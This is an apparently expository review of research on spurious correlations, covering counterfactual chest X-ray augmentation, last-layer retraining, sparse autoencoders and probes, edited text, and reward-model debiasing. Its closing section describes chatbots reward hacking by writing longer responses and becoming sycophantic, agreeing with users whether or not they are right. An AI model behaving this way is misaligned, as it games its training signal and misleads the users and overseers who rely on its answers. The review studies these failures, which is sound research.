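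Ibrahim and colleagues did not test plain oversampling, even though the sex labels would have made it easy. In Müller and Berens's experiment with the same two attributes, resampling alone raised the AUC on balanced X-rays from 79% to 88%. At the same bias level, and with all the labels, Ibrahim and colleagues gained less than 3 points. The networks and datasets differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think generated images are better than repeated real ones.

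At a bias level of 1, every man was healthy and every woman had effusion. The AUC was 50.3% without added images and at most 51.8% with fresh samples. Recording the confounder did not help because, without any bias-conflicting examples, sex and disease were perfectly correlated.

The results also depended on the rule for changing the other attributes. The first rule leaves them all unchanged. The second updates them according to their correlations in the data, so changing a patient from diseased to healthy also tends to make the patient younger, which strengthens the link between age and disease in the synthetic images. The third makes changes only from cause to effect, so changing age can change effusion, but not the reverse. The third rule performed well throughout a test on coloured digits with known causes, but when the researchers reversed its causal arrows, it did only as well as the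 worse of the other two. It therefore needs someone to supply the correct arrows, as the impossibility proofs would suggest.

### Changing the view of an X-ray

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used counterfactuals both to detect and to reduce a shortcut. The confounder was the X-ray view. Patients usually stand for a PA (back-to-front) X-ray, while those too ill to stand often have an AP (front-to-back) one. The researchers selected images from the NIH-14 collection so that a patient with effusion had a PA view with a probability between 0.50 and 0.95.

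At 0.95, effusion was present in 81.0% of the PA images and 0.6% of the AP images, and only 31 of the 5,904 images were AP views with effusion. At 0.50, the mildest setting, the rates were 17.9% and 9.9%, so there was still some bias.

To detect the shortcut, they generated the opposite view of each test image and counted how often the classifier's effusion prediction changed. This rate rose from 11% at the lowest bias to 47% at the highest. Ordinary flips, shifts and colour changes had no such effect. The AUC on real images declined more gradually and stayed between 72% and 84%, so it was a weaker sign of the shortcut.

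Xing and colleagues then augmented the training data with images whose view they had changed, and compared this with simply upsampling the rare combinations of view and disease. The change rates without either method differ from those above because this was a separate experiment.

| Bias | Treatment | Change rate | AUC, real images | AUC, view changed | AUC gap between views, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
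| 0.50 | None | 7.0% | 84.1% | 74.8% | 8.1 points |
| | Upsampling | 21.4% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 7.8 points |
| | Counterfactuals | 8.5% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 8.1 points |
| 0.75 | None | 25.3% | 81.6% | 66.3% | 6.2 points |
| | Upsampling | 30.7% | 82.1% | 70.3% | 7.8 points |
| | Counterfactuals | 10.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 7.8 points |
| 0.95 | None | 59.3% | 70.3% | 53.1% | 8.4 points |
| | Upsampling | 46.8% | 73.4% | 58.1% | 3.0 points |
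| | Counterfactuals | 11.5% | 71.2% | 68.3% | 7.1 points |

Counterfactuals kept the change rate near its lowest value at every bias level, while upsampling reduced it only at a bias of 0.95. On real images, however, counterfactuals had no clear advantage. At 0.95, upsampling had a smaller gap between views and a higher AUC, although the AUC difference was within the variation between runs.

The advantage of counterfactuals therefore appears mainly on generated images, and a classifier might do better on these just because it was trained on similar ones. To guard against this, Xing and colleagues used one generator for the training images and another for the test images. But both generators were the same kind of model adapted to the same X-ray collection, so they may share some errors.

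The comparison may also have been unfair to upsampling. The generators appear to have learned from the whole NIH-14 collection, not just the few thousand biased images, so they could have learned what effusion looks like in an AP view from many more examples than the 31 that upsampling repeated.

### Edits that also change the disease

Suppose that most women in the training data have effusion and most men do not. A generator used to change an image of a woman with effusion into an image of a man may also remove the fluid. If it does and the new image keeps the label "effusion", the augmentation adds a mislabeled example to the training data.

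Generators make unrequested changes like this. According to *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), a generator prompted to shrink an enlarged heart in an X-ray also removed the patient's pacemaker, but not the other medical devices. People with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, but shrinking the heart should not remove the pacemaker.

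A generator can also exaggerate a disease that it should leave unchanged. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) call this attribute amplification in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*. They trace it to training with hard labels, which record each attribute as either present or absent. A generator trained to match such labels can do so by turning a faint sign of disease into an obvious one.

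*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause. Many generators amplify the influence of the requested attributes to make an edit more convincing, but they use one strength setting for all of them. Making a patient look more clearly male can therefore also make the effusion more pronounced. The paper's method sets the strength separately for the attributes that should change and those that should not.

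They used classifiers to measure how much easier the unedited attributes were to recognise after an edit to the patient's sex. In MIMIC X-rays, the AUC for these attributes rose by 10.7 points with a single setting, 5.7 points with the 2024 method and 0.6 points with separate settings. Separate settings stop the generator from exaggerating attributes, but they do not undo a correlation it has already learned. They also assume that someone knows which attributes an edit should affect, and the researchers advise keeping strongly entangled attributes in the same group.

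Müller and Berens generated no images, so the leakage test was their equivalent check. Ibrahim and colleagues used separate predictors to check images after editing age, effusion or lung volume. When they changed lung volume, which should not affect the disease, the effusion status flipped about 31% of the time even under the causal rule. They did not report this check for edits to sex, or whether sex stayed the same when they edited the disease. They ran their checks on generators trained before they introduced the bias.

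Xing and colleagues used a separate classifier to check whether changing the sex or view in an image also changed its effusion status. The classifier found the original status in 80.7% of images after a change of sex and in 72.6% after a change of view. They trained one version of the classifier for each view so that it couldn't use the view as a shortcut. Some of the apparent changes in disease must be classifier errors, because its AUC on real images was only 86% for PA views and 81% for AP views.

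Xing and colleagues also ran six outside classifiers on images in which effusion had been edited. The classifiers agreed closely on which generators were best but not on how often an edit had worked. For Xing and colleagues' own generator, the success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier.

There also seems to be a trade-off between making an edit convincing and leaving the disease unchanged. One rival generator preserved effusion status in 88.7% of images after editing the sex, compared with 80.7% for Xing and colleagues' generator. But it changed the apparent sex only 81.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for theirs.

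Augmentation is riskiest when a generator trained on strongly biased data has to change the biased feature. None of these studies directly measured how often such a generator also changes the disease. Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained their generators on biased data, provide some indirect evidence. Their generated images usually improved the classifier a little, which would be unlikely if most of them had the wrong disease label.

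## Measurements inside trained networks

The checks on generated X-rays examined the finished images. Researchers can also look inside a trained network to see whether it already stores robust and biased features separately. If it does, a swapping method would only have to find the two sets of features, not create them.

### Image classifiers learn both kinds of feature

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can learn the robust feature well and still make predictions from the biased one. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps a trained network but discards its last layer, the linear classifier that turns the representation into a label. It then trains a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and biased feature is equally common. The table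 gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination:

| Dataset | Standard training | New last layer (DFR) | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO, which needs bias labels for the whole training set, while DFR needs them only for the small balanced set.

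Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that information. Its knowledge of birds may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, but the researchers found something similar in networks without pretraining. They stacked two images, using a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the biased feature and a harder image below as the robust one. When the two always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier could still identify the lower image with high accuracy if it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

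These results show that the representation often contains the robust feature in a form a linear classifier can read, but not that the two features are separate. In the earlier example of wings and sky, a linear classifier could read the wings perfectly from a mixed code that was useless for swapping. The balanced data also supply the knowledge that the impossibility proofs require, because someone has to decide which feature to balance.

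*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images for retraining and testing. Among lesions without a patch, DFR raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign ones from 94.3% to 77.7%.

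After retraining, images with patches were easier to classify in both classes (98.6% for malignant and 95.8% for benign), so the patch still affected the predictions. This may be because the new classifier could distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would reveal the label.

Le and colleagues then used heat maps to see which parts of an image activated each neuron (each number in the representation). Some neurons responded only to the lesion, and some only to the patch or other irrelevant areas. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. DFR kept some of these mixed neurons, although it set 96% of the weights to zero. The researchers caution that such heat maps may be inaccurate. If the heat maps are right, whole neurons can't be cleanly divided into a robust group and a biased group.

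### Unmixing a pretrained representation

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried both sorting the neurons and recombining them. They used Waterbirds and three frozen networks pretrained on other images. They scored each neuron by how much it depended on the bird's pixels compared with the background's.

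In ResNet-50, a classifier that used only the 100 most bird-focused of 2,048 neurons had a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 60.2% when it used all of them. A linear classifier trained on balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%. In DINOv2, a network trained without labels, keeping only the most bird-focused neurons lowered accuracy. The researchers concluded that DINOv2's individual neurons were probably neither purely robust nor purely biased.

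They then trained a linear encoder to turn the representation z into three parts: z_y for the bird, z_c for the background and z_n for everything else. The loss was

CE(bird) + CE + 10·‖ẑ − z‖ + 50·HSIC(z_y, z_c)

The first two terms train z_y and z_c to predict their own labels. The third is the error in rebuilding z from all three parts, and HSIC measures how dependent z_y and z_c are on each other. As in the X-ray experiments, the researchers first resampled the data so that bird and background were no longer correlated.

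With ResNet-50, a classifier that used only z_y reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group. Keeping only the 20 directions in which z_y varied most raised this to 81.7%, close to the limit of 82.9%. A linear transformation could therefore largely separate the mixed features, but learning it required the background label of every training picture. The improvement from keeping only 20 directions suggests that z_y still contained some information about the background. Darbinyan and colleagues did not test the effect of swapping the parts.

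### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models often look for features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as past tense, from the list of numbers h at some layer of the network. The probe calculates w·h + b, and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. High accuracy shows that h contains information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

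A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It turns h into a list f, usually a much longer one, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h:

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second favours lists with few active entries. The entries are called latents, and each active one adds its own direction, a column of W_d, to the rebuilt ĥ. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one concept.

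A correlational test checks whether a latent is active when a concept is present. An interventional test changes the latent's value and measures how the network's behavior changes. Steering sets the latent to a chosen value, usually a high one, and ablation usually sets it to zero.

The two tests can give different results. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines latents that pick out image regions important to a classifier. Ablating one of these latents across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and ablating it just where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. The classifier's evidence was evidently spread over many latents.

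### Four concepts in one sentence

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether these tools can separate concepts that are correlated. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so they knew four properties of each one:

- **Voice:** active or passive.
- **Tense:** present or past.
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative.
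- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other.

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers could set how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data, and they kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test data. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), and trained probes and several types of autoencoder on the models' activations.

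The first measure takes the latent that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. For probes, it uses the probe's output instead of a latent. A perfect score is 1, and a good method should keep its score as the concepts become more correlated in training.

Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9, but their scores were steady only up to about 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the model's internal representations of two sentences, generally scored lower than probes but stayed steady up to 1.0. Their theory assumes that only a few concepts change between the two sentences.

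The result at 1.0 is surprising because, as the researchers point out, two concepts that always occur together should be impossible to separate without further assumptions. The way they built the data may help explain it. They describe making positive sentiment more common in science sentences while leaving sentiment evenly distributed in the other domains, so even the most extreme dataset would have contained positive sentences about other subjects. The comparison with other autoencoders is also imperfect, because the shift autoencoders used the last layer of each model and the others used a middle layer.

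Further correlational tests measured how many concepts each latent helped to predict and how many latents it took to predict each concept. Most latents were informative about only one concept, which looks like good disentanglement, but each concept was spread over several latents. Adding latents to a probe generally helped little after about the first ten.

### Steering one concept moves others

Mueller and colleagues then steered the latent that correlated best with each concept, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept changed. They calculated two ratios:

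- **Selectivity** is the effect of a latent on its own concept, divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts.
- **Independence** is the effect on a concept of its own latent, divided by the sum of the effects on it of the other concepts' latents.

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended concept moved as much as all the unrelated ones combined. These are the averages, with the best result for any single latent or concept in brackets:

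| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the basic type) | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K (fixed number of active latents) | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
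| | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average is below 1. At a selectivity of 0.29, the unrelated concepts together moved more than three times as much as the intended one. This is still better than no selectivity. The four concepts have eleven possible values in total, and seven to nine of these are unrelated to any given target, so a latent that moved every value equally would have a selectivity of only 0.11 to 0.14.

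Stronger correlation between concepts in the training data did not consistently make steering worse. As correlation increased, the Top-K autoencoder became less selective on Pythia but more selective on Gemma. Steering therefore affected several concepts even when they were only weakly correlated in the training data.

When the researchers steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1), at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest value. The spillover therefore did not come from interactions between latents. However, the selectivity figures come only from the strongest setting, which pushes the model far outside its normal range, and gentler steering might be more selective.

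### Why a good correlation can mislead

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that correlational evidence does not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two numbers inside a network, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every natural input. One network's output copies x₁ and another's copies x₂. On natural inputs, the two networks give identical outputs, and x₁ predicts them perfectly. But changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed changes only the first network's output.

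The general proof works in the same way. Let F(x) be the network's output when its internal numbers are x. Choose a direction ζ in which natural inputs never differ, and a natural input x₁ (now a whole list of numbers). Define another possible network by

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on all natural inputs, so every correlation stays the same. But the effect of adding u to the activations changes by ζ·u, which could be any size and either sign unless u lies entirely within the directions in which activations naturally vary.

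This resembles the two stories about shape and colour, except that researchers can change a number inside a network and see what happens, whereas they usually cannot rerun the process that produced the labels. They can also calculate the gradient, which predicts the effect of a small change. These results show which features the network uses, but not which ones are robust.

Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes on four pairs of language model and autoencoder. When an ablation had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes did so in 17% to 35%. Part of the difference comes from cases where the probes predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. The probes read only the last word position, and many of the latents were active only at earlier positions.

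In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a correlational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. The researchers chose this example after the main analysis, so it is an illustration, not a typical case.

### When one latent has to cover two features

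Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes part of one feature into the latent for a correlated feature, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

The effect is easy to calculate for an autoencoder with one latent. Suppose that 30% of inputs show a bird alone, 10% show a bird with sky, and the rest show neither. Let bird and sky be perpendicular directions of length 1. These are the probabilities from one of the paper's toy examples, with concrete names added. If the latent's direction has length 1, and the autoencoder uses the same direction to read an input and to rebuild it, these are the squared errors:

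| Direction of the latent | Error, bird alone | Error, bird with sky | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.957 × bird + 0.290 × sky | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent reconstructs a lone bird slightly less well than the clean latent does, but it reconstructs birds with sky better. Its average error is 30% lower, so training favours it. A stronger penalty on active latents does not prevent the mixing in this example, because sky never appears without a bird and including it does not make the latent activate more often. If the features can also occur separately, a strong enough penalty can sometimes prevent the mixing. If they tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

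An autoencoder with enough latents learned the correct features in the toy examples where the features were only correlated. But language models probably represent more features than any current autoencoder has latents. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to autoencoders that had between 128 and 65,536, continued training, and measured how much of the new latents' directions disappeared from the old latents. Wider autoencoders had much less mixing, but none was free of it.

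Extra width can cause a different problem when one feature occurs only with another, as "New York" does with "city in the USA". A wide autoencoder may then have a latent for US cities that fails to respond to New York because a more specific latent responds instead. Chanin and colleagues could reduce one of the two problems by making the other worse, but could not eliminate both in general.

Mueller and colleagues' sentences varied in only a few ways, far fewer than natural text and images do, so their autoencoders may have had enough latents to avoid most of this mixing. That could be why each latent usually tracked one concept even when concepts were strongly correlated.

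### Removing a concept with a probe

Null-space projection uses probes to try to remove a biased feature from a representation. It trains a probe to predict the feature, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this several times. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this method can damage the robust feature even if the representation starts out perfectly disentangled.

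Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose that a representation stores profession as m, which is positive for nurses and negative for professors, and gender as g, which is positive for women and negative for men. Here are four invented training examples:

| Person | m | g | After removal, m becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
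| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female professor | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Male professor | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Male nurse | 1 | −3 | 2 |

A gender probe could use g alone and be right every time with a margin of 1, but a probe that uses (m + g)/√2 is also right every time and has a larger margin of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore produces the second probe, which weights profession and gender equally. Deleting its direction changes m to (m − g)/2. A fair profession classifier that used only m would then depend on gender, and it could no longer classify the female nurse or the male professor.

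Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with text. They started with classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a good removal method should have left their performance unchanged. In one test, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the two were correlated, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On synthetic sentences where task and concept matched 80% of the time, the classifier was already more sensitive to the concept than before the removal when its accuracy began to fall. At that point, changing the concept in the text shifted its prediction by about 25 percentage points.

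Adversarial removal, which trains a representation to make the concept hard to predict, also failed. It never removed the concept completely on the real datasets, and it caused one classifier that had not used the concept to start using it. A probe could not reveal this failure on biased data, because even a representation that encodes only the task helps to predict the concept there.

The proofs assume a fixed representation and linear classifiers, but the experiments did not need all of the proofs' assumptions.

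### A person decides what to delete

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed a biased feature without using any bias-conflicting examples. They trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did.

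Their method, SHIFT, works in four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each autoencoder latent were set to zero, and select the latents with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at text that activates each selected latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data with those latents still at zero.

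The first step found 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
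| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Delete the 55 latents that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With the extra training, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The latents the researchers chose by judgement also gave better worst-group accuracy than the same number chosen using balanced data and gender labels.

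This does not contradict the impossibility proofs, because SHIFT used two sources of information besides the training data. The language model and the autoencoder were trained on large collections of general text, in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated, and a person knew that the task was about profession. Someone who wanted a gender classifier could have used the same 67 latents and deleted the ones about nursing and teaching instead.

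Marks and colleagues demonstrated SHIFT on one pair of professions and a very small model. Researchers have since turned it into a benchmark for autoencoders. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), the benchmark deletes the latents identified with the biased feature and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The scores are hard to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found that changing one training setting improved this score but worsened another that should measure the same thing, and they could not fully explain why.

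### Moving a feature is harder than deleting it

SHIFT only had to stop the classifier from using gender. It could delete too much, because further training repaired some of the damage, and it could leave traces of gender as long as the classifier didn't use them. Feature swapping tolerates less error, because swapping the biased part must transfer the whole biased feature and change nothing else.

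Suppose a network stores the colour of a digit in ten equally important latents, and a swapping method puts six of them in the biased part. A probe could identify the colour perfectly from those six, but the other four would stay in the robust part and cause the leakage described earlier. Checking the robust part for colour as well would reveal the leakage, if the test used balanced data.

Even then, the swap could have side effects. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, most latents were informative about one concept, but steering them changed several. If swapping the biased part also changes the apparent shape of a digit, the new example may have the wrong label, and neither correlational test would detect this.

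DFA's accuracy on the bias labels is also correlational, so high accuracy does not show that swapping works. Lee and colleagues' swapping test was an intervention, but it showed only how far the classifier ignored the biased part. It did not show whether the swapped code represented the same digit in a new colour.

A more direct test would swap the parts and then check both features of the result with separate classifiers trained on balanced data. Xing and colleagues did something similar with their edited X-rays. The test requires bias labels for at least some examples, which DFA was designed to do without. None of the experiments on language models used swapped codes as training data, so they show how a swap could go wrong but not how much it would reduce accuracy.

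## Edited text and reward models

With text, a person or a language model can edit one feature of the input instead of swapping parts of a network's code. The editor has to know which features are robust, but the network does not have to separate them in advance.

### Film reviews edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit about 2,400 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each edited review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Researchers call the combined set of original and edited texts counterfactually augmented data.

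One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, but left "sports movie" alone.

Suppose 80 of the 100 reviews of sports films in the original data are negative. A classifier can get 80% of them right from the genre alone. Once editors have flipped every review, the combined data contain 100 negative and 100 positive reviews of sports films, so the genre no longer helps. The wording and the rating still help because they changed with the label. The editors did the reverse of feature swapping by replacing the robust part and changing the label to match, which also produces bias-conflicting examples.

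The table gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews for a linear classifier based on word frequencies and for BERT, a pretrained language model:

| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their edited copies | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

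The same workers edited the training and test reviews, so the edited test reviews favour models trained on the edits. But the edits also helped on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Training on edited reviews gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of unedited reviews in 14 of 15 combinations of classifier and test set. BERT gained about 4 to 5 percentage points on each test set.

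Editing also left traces. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Robust features that the editors leave alone

Later results were mixed, and Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If the editor of the sports review had changed "worst" but not the rating, "3 stars" would have appeared once with each label. After enough such edits, the rating would predict the label no better than the genre does. A classifier may therefore learn to ignore any robust feature that the editors leave unchanged.

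Joshi and He analysed such edits with a linear classifier and the Gaussian model of features that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. An ideal edit moves all the robust features to the average of the opposite class and leaves the biased ones alone. The fitted classifier then gives the biased features zero weight. If the edits change only some of the robust features, the classifier also gives zero weight to the robust features they leave unchanged.

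Let a be the edited share of the robust signal. Assume that the robust and biased signals are equally strong and that the noise has variance 1. Measure error as the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal robust classifier, on data where the biased features no longer match the label. Solving the model gives

error without edits = 1/6

error with partial edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

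With a = 1 the edits eliminate the error, but with a = 0.25 the error is 0.3, almost twice what it would be without edits. By this calculation, editing does harm whenever a is below one half. Joshi and He give a higher threshold of about 0.77, which does not seem to follow from the model as they describe it.

They then tested the idea on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted the edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type and trained on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples, and in the edited sets half were originals and half were edited copies.

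| Training examples | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each type of edit improved results on its own kind of test and worsened them on the others. A broader type, which replaced whole phrases, transferred better to other kinds of test. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits that replaced words raised accuracy on every type of test.

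Joshi and He also trained on all the types of edit together and tested on sentences from other sources. The edited data beat the same amount of unedited data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model than BERT, reached 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% without. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found no advantage over similar amounts of unedited data.

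In this kind of data, sentences with "not" or "no" are often contradictions, and the edits even strengthened this bias. On sentences where a negation word was misleading, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Film reviews may suit the method better than sentence pairs. A reviewer usually expresses an opinion in several ways, so an editor has to change many features to keep the review coherent, whereas changing one word can make two short sentences contradict each other. Looser edits may also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a language model rewrote reviews more freely, and in some settings this worked better than edits by hand.

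### What a reward model learns

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The training data for the reward model are comparisons: a prompt x, a response y₁ that someone preferred, and a response y₂ that they rejected. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the score r determines the probability of each preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

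If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so r will reflect anything that predicts them. Biased features include length, bold type, stock opening phrases and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 700,000 comparisons in which the longer response was preferred about 60% of the time. A classifier would gain little from such a weak feature, but a chatbot can exploit it on every prompt by writing longer responses, which researchers call reward hacking.

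Correcting one bias can make others worse, as it did with the backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), chatbots trained with a correction for length are most likely to become more sycophantic or to express more confidence instead.

Several recent methods delete biased features from a trained reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes a direction associated with agreeing with the user. It measures how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switches after the user suggests a wrong one. Removing this direction lowered the rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on maths questions.

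*HARVE* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) instead edit only the last linear layer, which turns the representation into a score. Averaged across five reward models, BiasReducer raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. Like SHIFT, these methods only have to stop the model from using a feature.

### Responses paired with other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, creates new comparisons without editing any text. It keeps the responses as they are and changes the prompt they answer. Suppose that one prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the dataset also has responses about tax and about Rome:

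| Prompt | Response A | Response B | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | Short, about eggs | Long with bold type, about tax | A is better |
| How to boil an egg | Long with bold type, about tax | Short, about Rome | Tie |

The method assumes that only features that depend on the prompt cause preferences, so it treats any feature of the responses alone, such as length or format, as an artifact. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary comparisons cannot always show whether an artifact affects preferences. Their proof covers the case in which the artifact and the true quality are perfectly correlated, so it is narrower than the result by Lin and colleagues.

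Combining each prompt with the responses to two others gives 14 new comparisons. In eight of them a relevant response beats an irrelevant one, and the other six are ties. In those eight, the winner is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter response. If the longer response wins 60% of the original comparisons, adding these eight to each original lowers the rate to (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 51%. Liu and colleagues kept only the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model predicted incorrectly or with low confidence.

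On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A chatbot trained with RRM wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5%, versus 33.5% for the other chatbot. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the pairing effective.

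Sycophancy does not fit the assumption, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. A flattering response to its own prompt counts as relevant, so the new comparisons do not discourage it. The assumption could also discard good qualities such as clarity, because a clear response and a garbled one would tie under an unrelated prompt.

### Responses rewritten by a language model

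*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which is closer to the edited film reviews. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Crome labels the improved version as better than the original, and the original as better than the worsened one. It also puts pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties.

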